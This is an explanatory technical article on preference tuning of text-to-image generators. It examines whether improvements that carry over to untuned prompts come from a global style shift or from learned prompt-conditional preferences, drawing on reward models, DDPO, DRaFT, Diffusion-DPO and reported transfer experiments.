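# Global style shift versus prompt-conditional preference learning in tuned image generators

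## How image generators are tuned on preferences, and why transfer is ambiguous

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. This does little to teach it which of two plausible pictures a person would prefer, so many developers add a stage called preference tuning, in which they train the generator further so that its images score higher with people or with a model that predicts people's choices. The generator before this stage is called the base model. Preference tuning is now common. For example, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large models.

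Preference tuning often changes the images a generator makes for prompts that developers did not use in tuning. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. They maximised the score from HPSv2, a model of human choices that tends to favour colourful, less photographic images. When they prompted the tuned generator for other subjects, the pictures had the same look as the animal pictures.

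This has two possible explanations. The tuned generator may have learned a prompt-conditional preference, meaning one whose effect on the image depends on what the prompt asks for. It would then have learned from the animals something about what people like in a picture of a given kind, and would apply that to kinds that were not used in tuning. Or the tuning may have produced a global style shift, a change that pushes images toward the same look whatever the prompt says. Pictures of teapots would then get that look too, and the generator would need no knowledge of what people like in a picture of a teapot.

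For most prompts, a global style shift and a prompt-conditional preference predict much the same picture. Someone who asks for a castle at sunset probably wants rich colour and fine detail, and a generator that adds them to everything will satisfy that person as well as one that adds them only where they fit. The two predict different pictures when the prompt calls for something else, such as a faded snapshot of a car park. A global style shift would make the snapshot glossy, while a prompt-conditional preference would leave it faded and perhaps make it a better faded snapshot. Tuning can also produce both, so the question is how much of the transfer each explains. Answering it requires some knowledge of how these generators work and what the tuning changes.

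### From noise to picture

Nearly all the generators at issue are diffusion models or flow models, and both make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The index $t$ runs from 0, where the image is clean, to $T$, where only noise is left, and the coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. The network, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy image $x_t$, the index $t$ and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. Training reduces the squared error between this prediction and the noise that was added.

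Sampling runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and has the network predict the noise in it. Subtracting that prediction gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}$$

Early estimates are blurry, so the sampler refines them in steps. It mixes the estimate with a slightly smaller share of noise to get $x_{t-1}$, then makes a new estimate from that. Clark and colleagues use 50 steps. Stable Diffusion runs the whole process on a compressed representation of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

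The generator receives the prompt as vectors from a text encoder, a network that represents the meaning of words as numbers. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) tunes only the network that removes the noise and leaves the text encoder and decoder unchanged. The prompt "a wolf" therefore produces the same vectors before and after tuning, and tuning changes only how the denoising network uses them.

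Flow models follow a simpler path, mixing image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_1$ is the noise. The network predicts the line's direction, $x_1 - x_0$, and the sampler uses that prediction to move back from noise to image. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, after a rescaling, both kinds of model perform the same update, in which the new image equals the old one plus the network's output times the change in noise level. Much of what holds for tuning one kind therefore applies to the other.

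Most of these generators also rely on classifier-free guidance, a sampling rule that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to work both with and without a prompt, by replacing the prompt with an empty one, $\varnothing$, in a random share of the training examples. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, and the sampler combines them:

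$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference that the prompt makes. With $\gamma = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the difference. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w$, where $\gamma = 1 + w$. They motivate it with Bayes' rule. If both predictions were exact, the formula would imitate sampling from $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$, which favours images from which the prompt is easy to guess. Real networks only approximate this, and Ho and Salimans warn that the bracketed term need not correspond to any actual classifier.

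The formula amplifies some learned changes more than others. Suppose tuning shifts the network's prediction at some step by a vector $d$. If the shift is the same with the prompt and with the empty prompt, the bracket does not change and the guided prediction moves by $d$. If the shift occurs only when a prompt is present, the guided prediction moves by $\gamma d$, five times as far at the $\gamma = 5$ that Black and colleagues use. A global style shift can take either form, since a look that appears with every written prompt may or may not appear with the empty one. The strength of the tuned look is therefore poor evidence for either reading unless one also knows how tuning changed the prediction for the empty prompt.

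Tuning may also change that second prediction, because the same weights produce both. Black and colleagues use the guided prediction during tuning as well as sampling, so the training signal reaches the network through both terms of that prediction.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person chooses between two images generated from the same prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected more than half a million of these for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application. A user writes a prompt, then picks the better of two images or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. The images came from several versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model, at various guidance strengths. The users were making images for themselves, so they knew what they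 meant by their prompts, which a paid annotator would have had to guess.

People cannot sit beside a training run and judge every image, so most methods put a reward model in their place. A reward model is a network that scores an image, usually together with its prompt, to predict human preference. The standard assumption, as Liu and colleagues set it out in their survey, is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ depend on the difference between their scores $r$:

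$$p(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their data, is a version of CLIP, which uses one network to turn the prompt into a vector and another to turn the image into a vector in the same space. The score is the inner product of the two vectors times a learned constant. In training, a tie gives each image a target of one half. Because some prompts contributed many comparisons, training gives less weight to comparisons whose prompts occur more often. Other reward models common in this literature are ImageReward, HPSv2 and its revision HPSv2.1, and the more recent model from *HPSv3* (2025).

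Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula. The data thus record that one image beat another for a certain prompt, and leave out why. A person may have preferred the sharper of two wolves because sharpness suits wolves, or because he or she prefers sharp pictures of anything. If enough choices have the second kind of reason behind them, a reward model can fit much of the data by scoring sharpness and paying little attention to the prompt. (Whether existing reward models do lean toward one look is a question with its own evidence.)

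Some rewards give an image the same score whatever prompt produced it. The LAION aesthetics predictor, which Black and colleagues use as one of their rewards, is a linear function of an image's CLIP vector, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Tuning a generator on it may still change different images in different ways, because they start out different, but the reward contains no information about which images suit which prompts.

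### Three ways to tune

Tuning with a reward model aims to raise the average score the model gives the generator's images. Many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base generator, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The methods differ in how they use the score to update the generator's weights.

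Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses each image's score without differentiating the scoring function. DDPO, introduced by Black and colleagues, treats each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, less noisy image. The reward is given only after the last step. Because each step adds random noise, its probability can be computed exactly, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely.

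The usual sampler for flow models adds no noise along the way, which leaves such a method with no alternatives to compare. In 2025 two groups solved this by writing the sampler as a random process: Xue and colleagues with DanceGRPO, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*. The added noise comes with a correction, so that in theory the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same. Both methods generate a group of images for each prompt, 24 in the case of Flow-GRPO, and give each image an advantage:

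$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An image counts as good only if it scores higher than the others generated for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO includes the penalty for deviating from the base model, while DanceGRPO omits it by default. Methods in this family have since spread to video, speech and 3D generation, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

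Reward backpropagation uses the reward model's internal workings as well as its score. PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so one can calculate how each part of an image would have to change to raise the score. DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, carries that calculation back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Going back through all 50 steps takes a lot of computation, so they usually go through only the last few, or only the last one. ReFL, an earlier related method, stops sampling at a random late step and scores the network's estimate of the finished image.

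Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues adapted from a method for language models, trains directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) motivates this by the drawbacks of reinforcement learning, which needs fresh images at every update and several large models in memory, and can let a generator exploit flaws in the reward. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the loss in *DeDPO*. Training adds noise to a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt, and the generator being trained and a frozen copy of the base model each predict that noise. The loss falls as the generator's error, relative to the frozen copy's, drops on the preferred image or rises on the rejected one. The comparison with the frozen copy also keeps the generator from drifting too far from the base model.

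These methods differ in compute requirements and stability, but all of them leave the ambiguity unresolved. Each relies on comparisons between images for the same prompt, either directly or through a reward model trained on such comparisons. If images with the same feature are preferred across many prompts, training repeatedly adjusts the weights toward that feature, and nothing in the procedure specifies that the change should apply only to animals.

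### LoRA adapters

Most of these experiments do not change all the weights of the generator. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. Much of a neural network consists of weight matrices that multiply an input $x$. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and adds a trainable update to it:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. At rank 32, which Flow-GRPO uses, the update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the first image in a tuning run is exactly what the base model would produce. Together, these small matrices make up the LoRA adapter.

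The main reason to use an adapter is to save memory. Training stores extra quantities for every weight it changes, and backpropagation through a chain of sampling steps already uses a lot of memory. Adapters are also easy to scale and combine. Clark and colleagues multiply theirs by a number between 0 and 1 to get a generator partway between base and tuned, and add together adapters trained on different rewards. Black and colleagues are an exception, since they tune the whole denoising network in their main experiments and use LoRA only for one comparison.

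Adapters are useful for studying transfer because they isolate what tuning added. A researcher can examine $BA$ by itself or attach it to another checkpoint (another saved version of a model's weights). Although the same $BA$ applies to every prompt, its effect can vary with the prompt, because the adapter contributes $BAx$, and $x$ carries information about the prompt and the picture so far. The adapter pushes every image the same way if $A$ picks up something present in the input for every prompt, but if $A$ picks up something present only for portraits, the adapter changes portraits and leaves landscapes nearly unchanged.

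## What the training objective predicts under each reading

Whether tuning changes all images in the same way depends first on what the training rewards. The usual objective has an exact solution, from which we can derive how a global style shift and a prompt-conditional preference would each change the images.

### The optimum

The survey by Liu and colleagues writes the objective as the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

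$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|c)}\,r(x,c)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x|c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the tuned generator, the prompts $c$ come from the training set, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible generator is

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x|c)\,\exp\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big)}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $c$ add up to one. To see why, substitute $p^*$ back into the objective. For each prompt, the objective then equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta \log Z(c)$. The second term does not depend on $p$. The first is never above zero, and reaches zero only when $p = p^*$.

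The solution reweights the images the base model already makes. If one image's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7. Images that the base model almost never makes for a prompt stay rare unless their reward is very high, so the prompt "a dog" will not start producing castles just because castles score well.

Diffusion-DPO trains on preference pairs without a reward model, but it has the same target. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{base}}) + \beta \log Z(c)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels, as *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows. The resulting loss is written in the generator's probabilities, and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with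 Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) describes it as logistic regression on log-odds.

Real tuning reaches this optimum only roughly. Some methods omit the penalty, and Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that a generator free to take any form would then produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. If the reward ignored the prompt, that would be the same image for every prompt. In practice, training stops earlier, and the size of the network or adapter limits what it can learn. A gap remains even with the penalty. When Jiang and colleagues tuned a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters, half of them marked as preferred, the model missed the ideal distribution and, after long training, lost much of the variety it should have kept. The formula therefore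 predicts the pattern of change across prompts better than its exact size.

### Splitting the reward

To separate the two readings, let $g(x)$ be the average reward that image $x$ would receive across all the training prompts, and let $h(x,c)$ be the rest:

$$r(x,c) = g(x) + h(x,c), \qquad g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'}\,r(x,c')$$

Substituting this into the optimum and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p^*(x|c) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x|c) = \frac{g(x)}{\beta} + \frac{h(x,c)}{\beta} - \log Z(c)$$

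If $h$ is zero, tuning changes log-probabilities by the same function of the image for every prompt, up to the constant $\log Z(c)$. For any two images, the logarithm of their relative probability changes by $[g(x_1)-g(x_2)]/\beta$, whatever the prompt. This is a global style shift in its exact form. A prompt-conditional preference needs an $h$ that ranks images differently for different prompts. (A part of $h$ that depended only on the prompt would have no effect, because $Z(c)$ would absorb it.)

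The average $g$ includes odd pairings, such as a picture of a dog scored against a prompt for a teapot. It may also reward content, not only style. For example, if many training prompts ask for portraits, pictures of faces will have a high average. This effect is limited because nearly all the images the base model makes for "a dog" contain dogs, so the relevant comparisons are between pictures of dogs.

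Language-model researchers have made similar splits. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) separates the intention in a prompt from factors that do not depend on context. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide a reward into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part, and warn against using a plain average for the first. In their example, one answer scores a million to its rival's zero on 0.1% of prompts and loses by one point on the rest. It averages about 1,000 and the rival 0.999, although the rival is better on almost every prompt. They instead look for the score gap that, when subtracted on every prompt, leaves the two answers equally likely to win on average. In the example, this gap is about one point in the rival's favour. The plain average suits the algebra above, but anyone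 who estimates $g$ from a real reward model should check that a few extreme prompts do not dominate it.

### A dog and a pencil sketch

Suppose the base model produces glossy images 50% of the time for "a dog" and 5% of the time for "a rough pencil sketch of a dog". The odds of gloss are then 1 to 1 and 1 to 19. If the reward is higher for glossy images by the same amount for every prompt and depends on nothing else, tuning multiplies both odds by the same factor. The table compares two such shifts with a conditional preference that multiplies the odds by nine for the plain prompt and divides them by nine for the sketch.

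| | Glossy, "a dog" | Glossy, "a rough pencil sketch of a dog" | Log-odds shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 5% | – |
| Global shift, ninefold | 90% | 32% | +2.2 and +2.2 |
| Global shift, 99-fold | 99% | 84% | +4.6 and +4.6 |
| Conditional preference | 90% | 0.6% | +2.2 and −2.2 |

After the ninefold global shift, nine tenths of the dogs are glossy but only a third of the sketches, and the whole difference comes from the base model. Someone who saw only the tuned images might wrongly conclude that the generator had learned to keep sketches rough. Comparing changes in percentage points can also mislead. The ninefold shift adds more for the dog than for the sketch (40 points against 27), while the 99-fold shift adds more for the sketch (79 against 49), even though both shifts treat the two prompts identically.

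The log-odds shift removes this dependence on the starting point. It is the change that tuning makes in the logarithm of the odds of a given look, for a given prompt:

$$s(c) = \log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(c)}{1-P_{\text{tuned}}(c)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{base}}(c)}{1-P_{\text{base}}(c)}$$

A global shift toward gloss gives the same $s$ for every prompt, while a conditional preference gives an $s$ that varies by prompt. In the idealised formula for classifier-free guidance, the guidance strength may multiply a global shift, but by the same factor for every prompt. The comparison therefore still works if both generators use the same strength.

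The measure has two weaknesses. First, its estimates are unreliable when nearly all or nearly none of the images are glossy. In a sample of 100 images, 99 glossy ones give log-odds of 4.6 and 100 give infinity. Second, the equal shift holds exactly for any pair of images, but for glossy and non-glossy images as groups it holds only if the reward is constant within each group. If the reward also favours bright colour, and glossy dogs are more colourful than glossy sketches, the shifts will differ somewhat even when $h$ is zero. Equal shifts across very different prompts are therefore good evidence for a global style shift, while small differences between them are weak evidence for a conditional preference.

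The split between $g$ and $h$ also depends on the mix of training prompts. For the conditional preference in the table, if the two kinds of prompt are equally common in training, the average shift is zero and $h$ accounts for the whole effect. If 95% of the prompts resemble "a dog" and 5% resemble the sketch prompt, the average shift is about +2.0. A generator that learned only this average would make about 28% of its sketches glossy, although the choices in its training data favoured rough ones.

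### Why training may favour the shared part

A generator at the exact optimum would fully reflect both parts of the reward. But training approaches that optimum in small steps, and according to one argument from the general theory of neural networks, the early steps mostly teach the generator what many prompts have in common. That this applies to image generators is still largely an inference.

Each training example has a gradient, which determines the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. A training step follows the average of these gradients. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that changes which help many examples reinforce each other in the average, so the network learns them more readily than changes which help only one. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear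 model and four training examples. Each example has one input feature of its own and one that all four share. In the average gradient, the component for the shared feature is four times as large as that for any other feature.

Preference tuning combines prompts in a similar way. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) writes the gradient for a batch as a sum of one contribution per prompt, with eight prompts per batch and 24 images per prompt. As in Flow-GRPO, an image's reward matters only relative to the other images for the same prompt. If glossier images score higher for most prompts, most contributions will include a push toward gloss, and these pushes add up. A cat image may also have scored higher because of its whiskers, and a bicycle image because of its spokes. But the changes that improve whiskers and spokes have little in common, so averaging across prompts dilutes them, and they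 partly cancel where they conflict.

The mathematics of learning from pairs shows the same effect. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses direct preference optimisation for a simple model in which the log-probability of an output is a weighted sum of its features. Some features are relevant to the preference and others only correlate with it in the training data, but using either kind to predict the winner lowers the loss. When training starts from the reference weights, the first gradient step is proportional to the average difference in features between winners and losers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a paper on language models, accordingly notes that a model starts learning an average difference in irrelevant features at the first gradient step.

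Suppose 90% of the pairs come from ordinary prompts, where the winner is one unit glossier than the loser, and 10% come from sketch prompts, where the winner is one unit less glossy. The model has one feature for gloss and another for gloss in a sketch. The average difference between winner and loser is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the first feature and −0.1 for the second. After one training step, the push toward gloss is 0.8 for ordinary prompts and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for sketches. The model then favours glossy sketches, even though the less glossy image won every sketch pair. Further training on these pairs would correct this, because the sketch pairs are the ones the model gets wrong.

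That correction also limits the argument. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that the intuition about shared gradients holds only at the very start of training, because difficult examples dominate once the network gets the ordinary ones right. Something similar should happen when rewards are standardised within groups. Once every image in a group is glossy, gloss no longer separates high-scoring images from low-scoring ones, and other differences determine the scores. The argument therefore predicts a global look early in tuning and more dependence on the prompt later, if training lasts long enough and the reward reflects prompt-specific preferences.

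Chatterjee claims that similar examples have similar gradients, so a thousand sketch prompts could reinforce one another just as a thousand portrait prompts could. Under this theory, the network can learn preferences that not all prompts share, but it is less likely to learn a preference that applies to few of the training prompts.

The clearest test of this idea comes from reward models for language. Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the longer answer wins in 80% of the pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free part of the reward grew much faster than the prompt-related part. Prioritizing pairs that the prompt-free part did not already explain raised the average score on Reward-Bench, a standard test of reward models, from 50.6 to 55.8. In another experiment, they copied some of the pairs, swapped the winner and the loser, and justified the swap by adding a request for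 the longest or shortest possible answer to the prompt. A model that used the prompts could have learned from both versions, but ordinary training produced a reward dominated by the prompt-free part. The average score was 46.4, compared with 52.0 for training without the added pairs. A network can therefore fail to learn a conditional preference even when the data contain it, though this experiment used a reward model with one billion parameters and tested a bias toward length.

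The closest experiment in image generators is *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025). The two images in a preference pair usually differ in background and style as well as in how well they match the prompt. To remove the irrelevant differences, Hu, Zhang and Kuang regenerated a badly matching image from the same noise, copying in the relevant part of a better image at each denoising step. The result matches the prompt but otherwise looks like the badly matching image. Stable Diffusion followed prompts better after tuning on these pairs than after tuning on ordinary ones, which fits the view that incidental differences interfere with learning what the prompt requires. However, the experiment does not show that ordinary pairs produce a global style, because it measured fidelity to the prompt and the incidental differences may not all have favoured one look.

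The argument also depends on style differences being common in the data and on annotators consistently preferring the same style. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) supports the first condition. PickScore gives the two images similar scores in most pairs in the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset, and the images in such pairs usually differ only in style. But Yang and colleagues suggest that different annotators might make opposite choices in these pairs. If so, many of the style preferences would cancel out in training, and only a consistent preference for one style would accumulate.

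Tuned generators often end up with a shared look. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found saturated colours with one reward and plain, object-centred scenes with others. In *Towards Better Alignment* (2025), a reward for matching the prompt turned every image for one prompt template into a cartoon. The argument from shared gradients would explain such results, but so would a reward that scores that look higher.

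A direct test would compare gradients from different prompts. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes a measure from Fort and colleagues, the dot product of the gradients from two examples. A positive value means that a training step that helps one example also helps the other. Researchers could compute this for pairs of unrelated prompts during preference tuning, then apply only the shared part of the update to see whether it changes the look of the images. *SPROUT* uses the length of each prompt's gradient to choose prompts, but length does not show whether two prompts' gradients point in the same direction.

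### What would count as learning the concept

People sometimes say that a tuned generator has understood what makes a good picture. This claim is testable if it means that the effect of tuning varies with the prompt as people's preferences do, does not override an explicit request for the opposite, and involves different visual features in different kinds of image.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a person chooses image $x_1$ over $x_2$ equal the difference between their rewards for that prompt. At the optimum, tuning shifts the model's log-odds of generating $x_1$ rather than $x_2$ by that difference divided by $\beta$. A plot of this shift against the log-odds of people's choices across many prompts is a straight line through zero with slope $1/\beta$ if the model has learned the conditional preference perfectly, and a flat line if tuning has caused a global style shift.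 For example, if 75% of people choose the glossy dog and 25% the glossy sketch, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the shifts are +2.2 and −2.2, as in the last row of the table.

The slope also explains why a strong, uniform look within one kind of image does little to distinguish the two readings. With $\beta = 0.1$, if 55% of people prefer glossy dogs, the odds of gloss are multiplied by about 7.4, which raises its share from 50% of images to 88%. Nearly all the dogs then look alike, even though the generator has learned the preference correctly. The test set therefore has to include prompts for which people do not prefer gloss.

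An opposite-style prompt, which explicitly asks for a look the tuning discouraged, provides such a contrast. If the tuned generator follows the request, the log-odds shift toward gloss should be zero or negative for "a blurry snapshot of a dog". Producing fewer glossy images for that prompt than for "a dog" is not enough, since the ninefold global shift would also produce that result. Even with a zero or negative shift, the generator may have learned only to respond to the word "blurry". A prompt that implies blur without naming it, such as a photograph taken from a moving train at night, would help rule this out.

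If a generator has learned a prompt-conditional preference for well-made pictures, tuning should change different visual features for different prompts. Good lighting may be soft in a portrait and harsh in a still from a crime film. If tuning adds soft light and a blurred background to both, a global style shift is the simpler explanation. Some variation between prompts will arise even without a conditional preference. A generator tuned on the LAION aesthetics predictor, which ignores the prompt, would show how much to expect.

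A tuned generator may also fall between the two readings. Suppose the log-odds shift toward gloss is +2.2 for "a dog" and +1.1 for the pencil sketch. If the two prompts count equally, the shared part is +1.65, and the conditional part is +0.55 for the dog and −0.55 for the sketch. Gloss rises from 5% to 14% of the sketches, which is worse for people who want them rough, but a full global shift of +2.2 would raise it to 32%. The balance can also differ between features. The same generator might saturate the colours in every picture but have learned which framing suits a portrait and which suits a landscape.

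## Tests on prompts the model was not tuned on

### From animals to toasters

Black and colleagues reported an early case of transfer. They used DDPO to raise the LAION aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same 45 animal names that Clark and colleagues later used, and the generator's images changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. During training, they also tracked the score on two lists of new prompts, one of 38 other animals and one of 50 everyday objects such as a toaster, a chair and a coffee cup. The score rose on both lists, though less for the objects. They had thought tuning would more likely affect only prompts similar to the training prompts. They compared the result to language models that improve in other languages after instruction tuning almost entirely in English.

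A global style shift explains most of this. The aesthetics predictor does not take the prompt as input, and the images that people rated highest in its training data were mostly artwork. A generator that turns everything into a drawing will therefore score well on prompts for toasters, even if it has learned nothing about them.

The weaker effect on objects suggests that the shift was not uniform, but it is poor evidence for a prompt-conditional preference, because the reward did not favor making toasters less artistic than wolves. More likely, the weight changes respond partly to features that animals share, so the effect weakens as prompts become less similar to the training prompts, regardless of what people want for those prompts. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because Clark and colleagues report that the original aesthetic experiments had a bug in the reward code.

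### The cartoon drift

In a separate run, Black and colleagues rewarded the generator for following the prompt. They combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. LLaVA, a model that can describe images, wrote a short description of each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Tuning made the pictures much more faithful to their prompts, even for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", on which the base model had never succeeded. Because there were no successful pictures to reinforce for these prompts, their pictures could improve only through what the generator learned from other prompts.

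The improvement extended to new animals and new activities, such as a duck taking an exam. Black and colleagues found that it was much more limited for inanimate subjects, such as a tree riding a bike. A global style shift cannot explain this transfer, because applying the same style to every image would not make the duck take an exam. The generator seems to have learned to follow prompts of this kind more closely, with effects on the picture that depend on the prompt.

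But nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons or artwork, which the reward was not designed to encourage. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Animals doing human activities probably appear more often as cartoons than as photographs in the base model's training data, so a cartoon may be the easiest way for the generator to match the prompt. Or simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognise.

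*Towards Better Alignment* develops the first explanation. DDPO gives every denoising step the same credit for the final score, although early steps set the layout, middle steps the style and late steps the details. If cartoons of a bear washing dishes tend to score higher than photographs, training reinforces the steps that made the picture a cartoon as well as the steps that added the dishes.

To remove this shortcut, the paper introduces a method that runs the sampler partway and then finishes the same half-made image three times with different noise. Training uses the best and worst of the three. Because they start from the same half-made image, they usually share a style, so style cannot explain much of the difference in their scores. Training begins with the last denoising steps and gradually takes in earlier ones. (The protection should weaken as it does so, since the three images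 then have less in common.)

*Towards Better Alignment* used CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt as the reward. DDPO produced the all-cartoon pictures mentioned earlier, while the branching method kept the base model's styles. On new prompts built from the same template, DDPO raised the score from 0.352 to 0.370, and branching raised it to 0.375. On new prompts naming a colour and a fruit or vegetable, DDPO barely changed the score (0.317 to 0.318), while branching raised it to 0.325.

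The gain was larger with the cartoon look removed, which suggests that the look did not produce the better match. The drift also appeared with CLIP as the reward, so it was not specific to LLaVA, although cartoons may also be easier for CLIP to recognise. A single DDPO run can thus produce both a global style shift and a separate, prompt-dependent improvement in content.

### Transfer between large prompt sets

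Clark and colleagues offer only sample images as evidence that style spreads from animals to other subjects. But they did measure transfer between two large prompt sets, using DRaFT with HPSv2 as the reward. They tuned one generator on Pick-a-Pic prompts and another on the training prompts of HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2. They then tested both on HPDv2's benchmark prompts, which fall into four categories.

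The average HPSv2 score was 0.270 for the base model, 0.354 after tuning on HPDv2 prompts and 0.335 after tuning on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Tuning on Pick-a-Pic prompts thus gave 78% of the gain from tuning on HPDv2 prompts. The table shows the gains by category, along with those of a generator tuned on PickScore instead of HPSv2.

| Reward and training prompts | Animation | Concept art | Painting | Photo |
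|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, HPDv2 prompts | +0.083 | +0.089 | +0.089 | +0.075 |
| HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic prompts | +0.068 | +0.071 | +0.074 | +0.048 |
| PickScore, HPDv2 prompts | +0.015 | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.020 |

Photo prompts gain least when HPSv2 is the reward. A global shift toward the colourful, less photographic look that HPSv2 scores highly could explain this, because it would help paintings more than photos. The base model scores 0.273 on both animation and photo prompts, so the difference in their gains is not due to different starting scores. But photos may have a lower maximum HPSv2 score.

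Comparing the first two rows gives some support to the opposite conclusion. Tuning on Pick-a-Pic prompts gives 80% to 83% of the gain in the first three categories, but only 64% for photos. HPDv2 draws some of its prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, so the generator tuned on HPDv2 prompts may have learned something specific to photos. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it did, or whether the two prompt sets produced different global looks, with the one from Pick-a-Pic less suited to photos.

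Transfer between rewards was weaker. Tuning on PickScore raised the average HPSv2 score by 0.018, about a fifth of the gain from tuning on HPSv2. This shows the generator did not merely exploit flaws peculiar to PickScore. However, both reward models start from the same kind of CLIP network and are trained on people's choices between generated images. If both rate a certain look highly, a global shift toward it would raise both scores.

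### Collapse under long training

With the aesthetic reward and the 45 animal names, every method Clark and colleagues tried improved the pictures at first but eventually produced nearly identical ones. They tried to prevent this by randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the reward network during training, but it still happened. Adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

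*PRDP* (2024) reproduces the collapse with DDPO. After long training on the same 45 names, DDPO produced similar images regardless of the prompt. The paper's own method, proximal reward difference prediction, includes the penalty for moving away from the base model. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) it also collapsed, but with $\beta = 10$ it raised the aesthetic score and still produced the right animals.

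The theory predicts this result when the reward ignores the prompt and the penalty is weak or absent. Here the global shift is so strong that it replaces the subject as well as the style. The score can therefore rise steadily while the generator stops responding to the prompt. This result does not show that milder tuning with a prompt-dependent reward is also mostly global.

### What happens beyond the narrow set

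Other researchers later tested the DDPO generators on much more varied prompts, with poor results. *ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning a replacement for the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, compares them with plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPDv2 benchmark and Parti-Prompts, a set of 1,632 prompts. *TextCraftor* (2024), which tunes the text encoder instead of the denoising network, also tests DDPO generators on Parti-Prompts.

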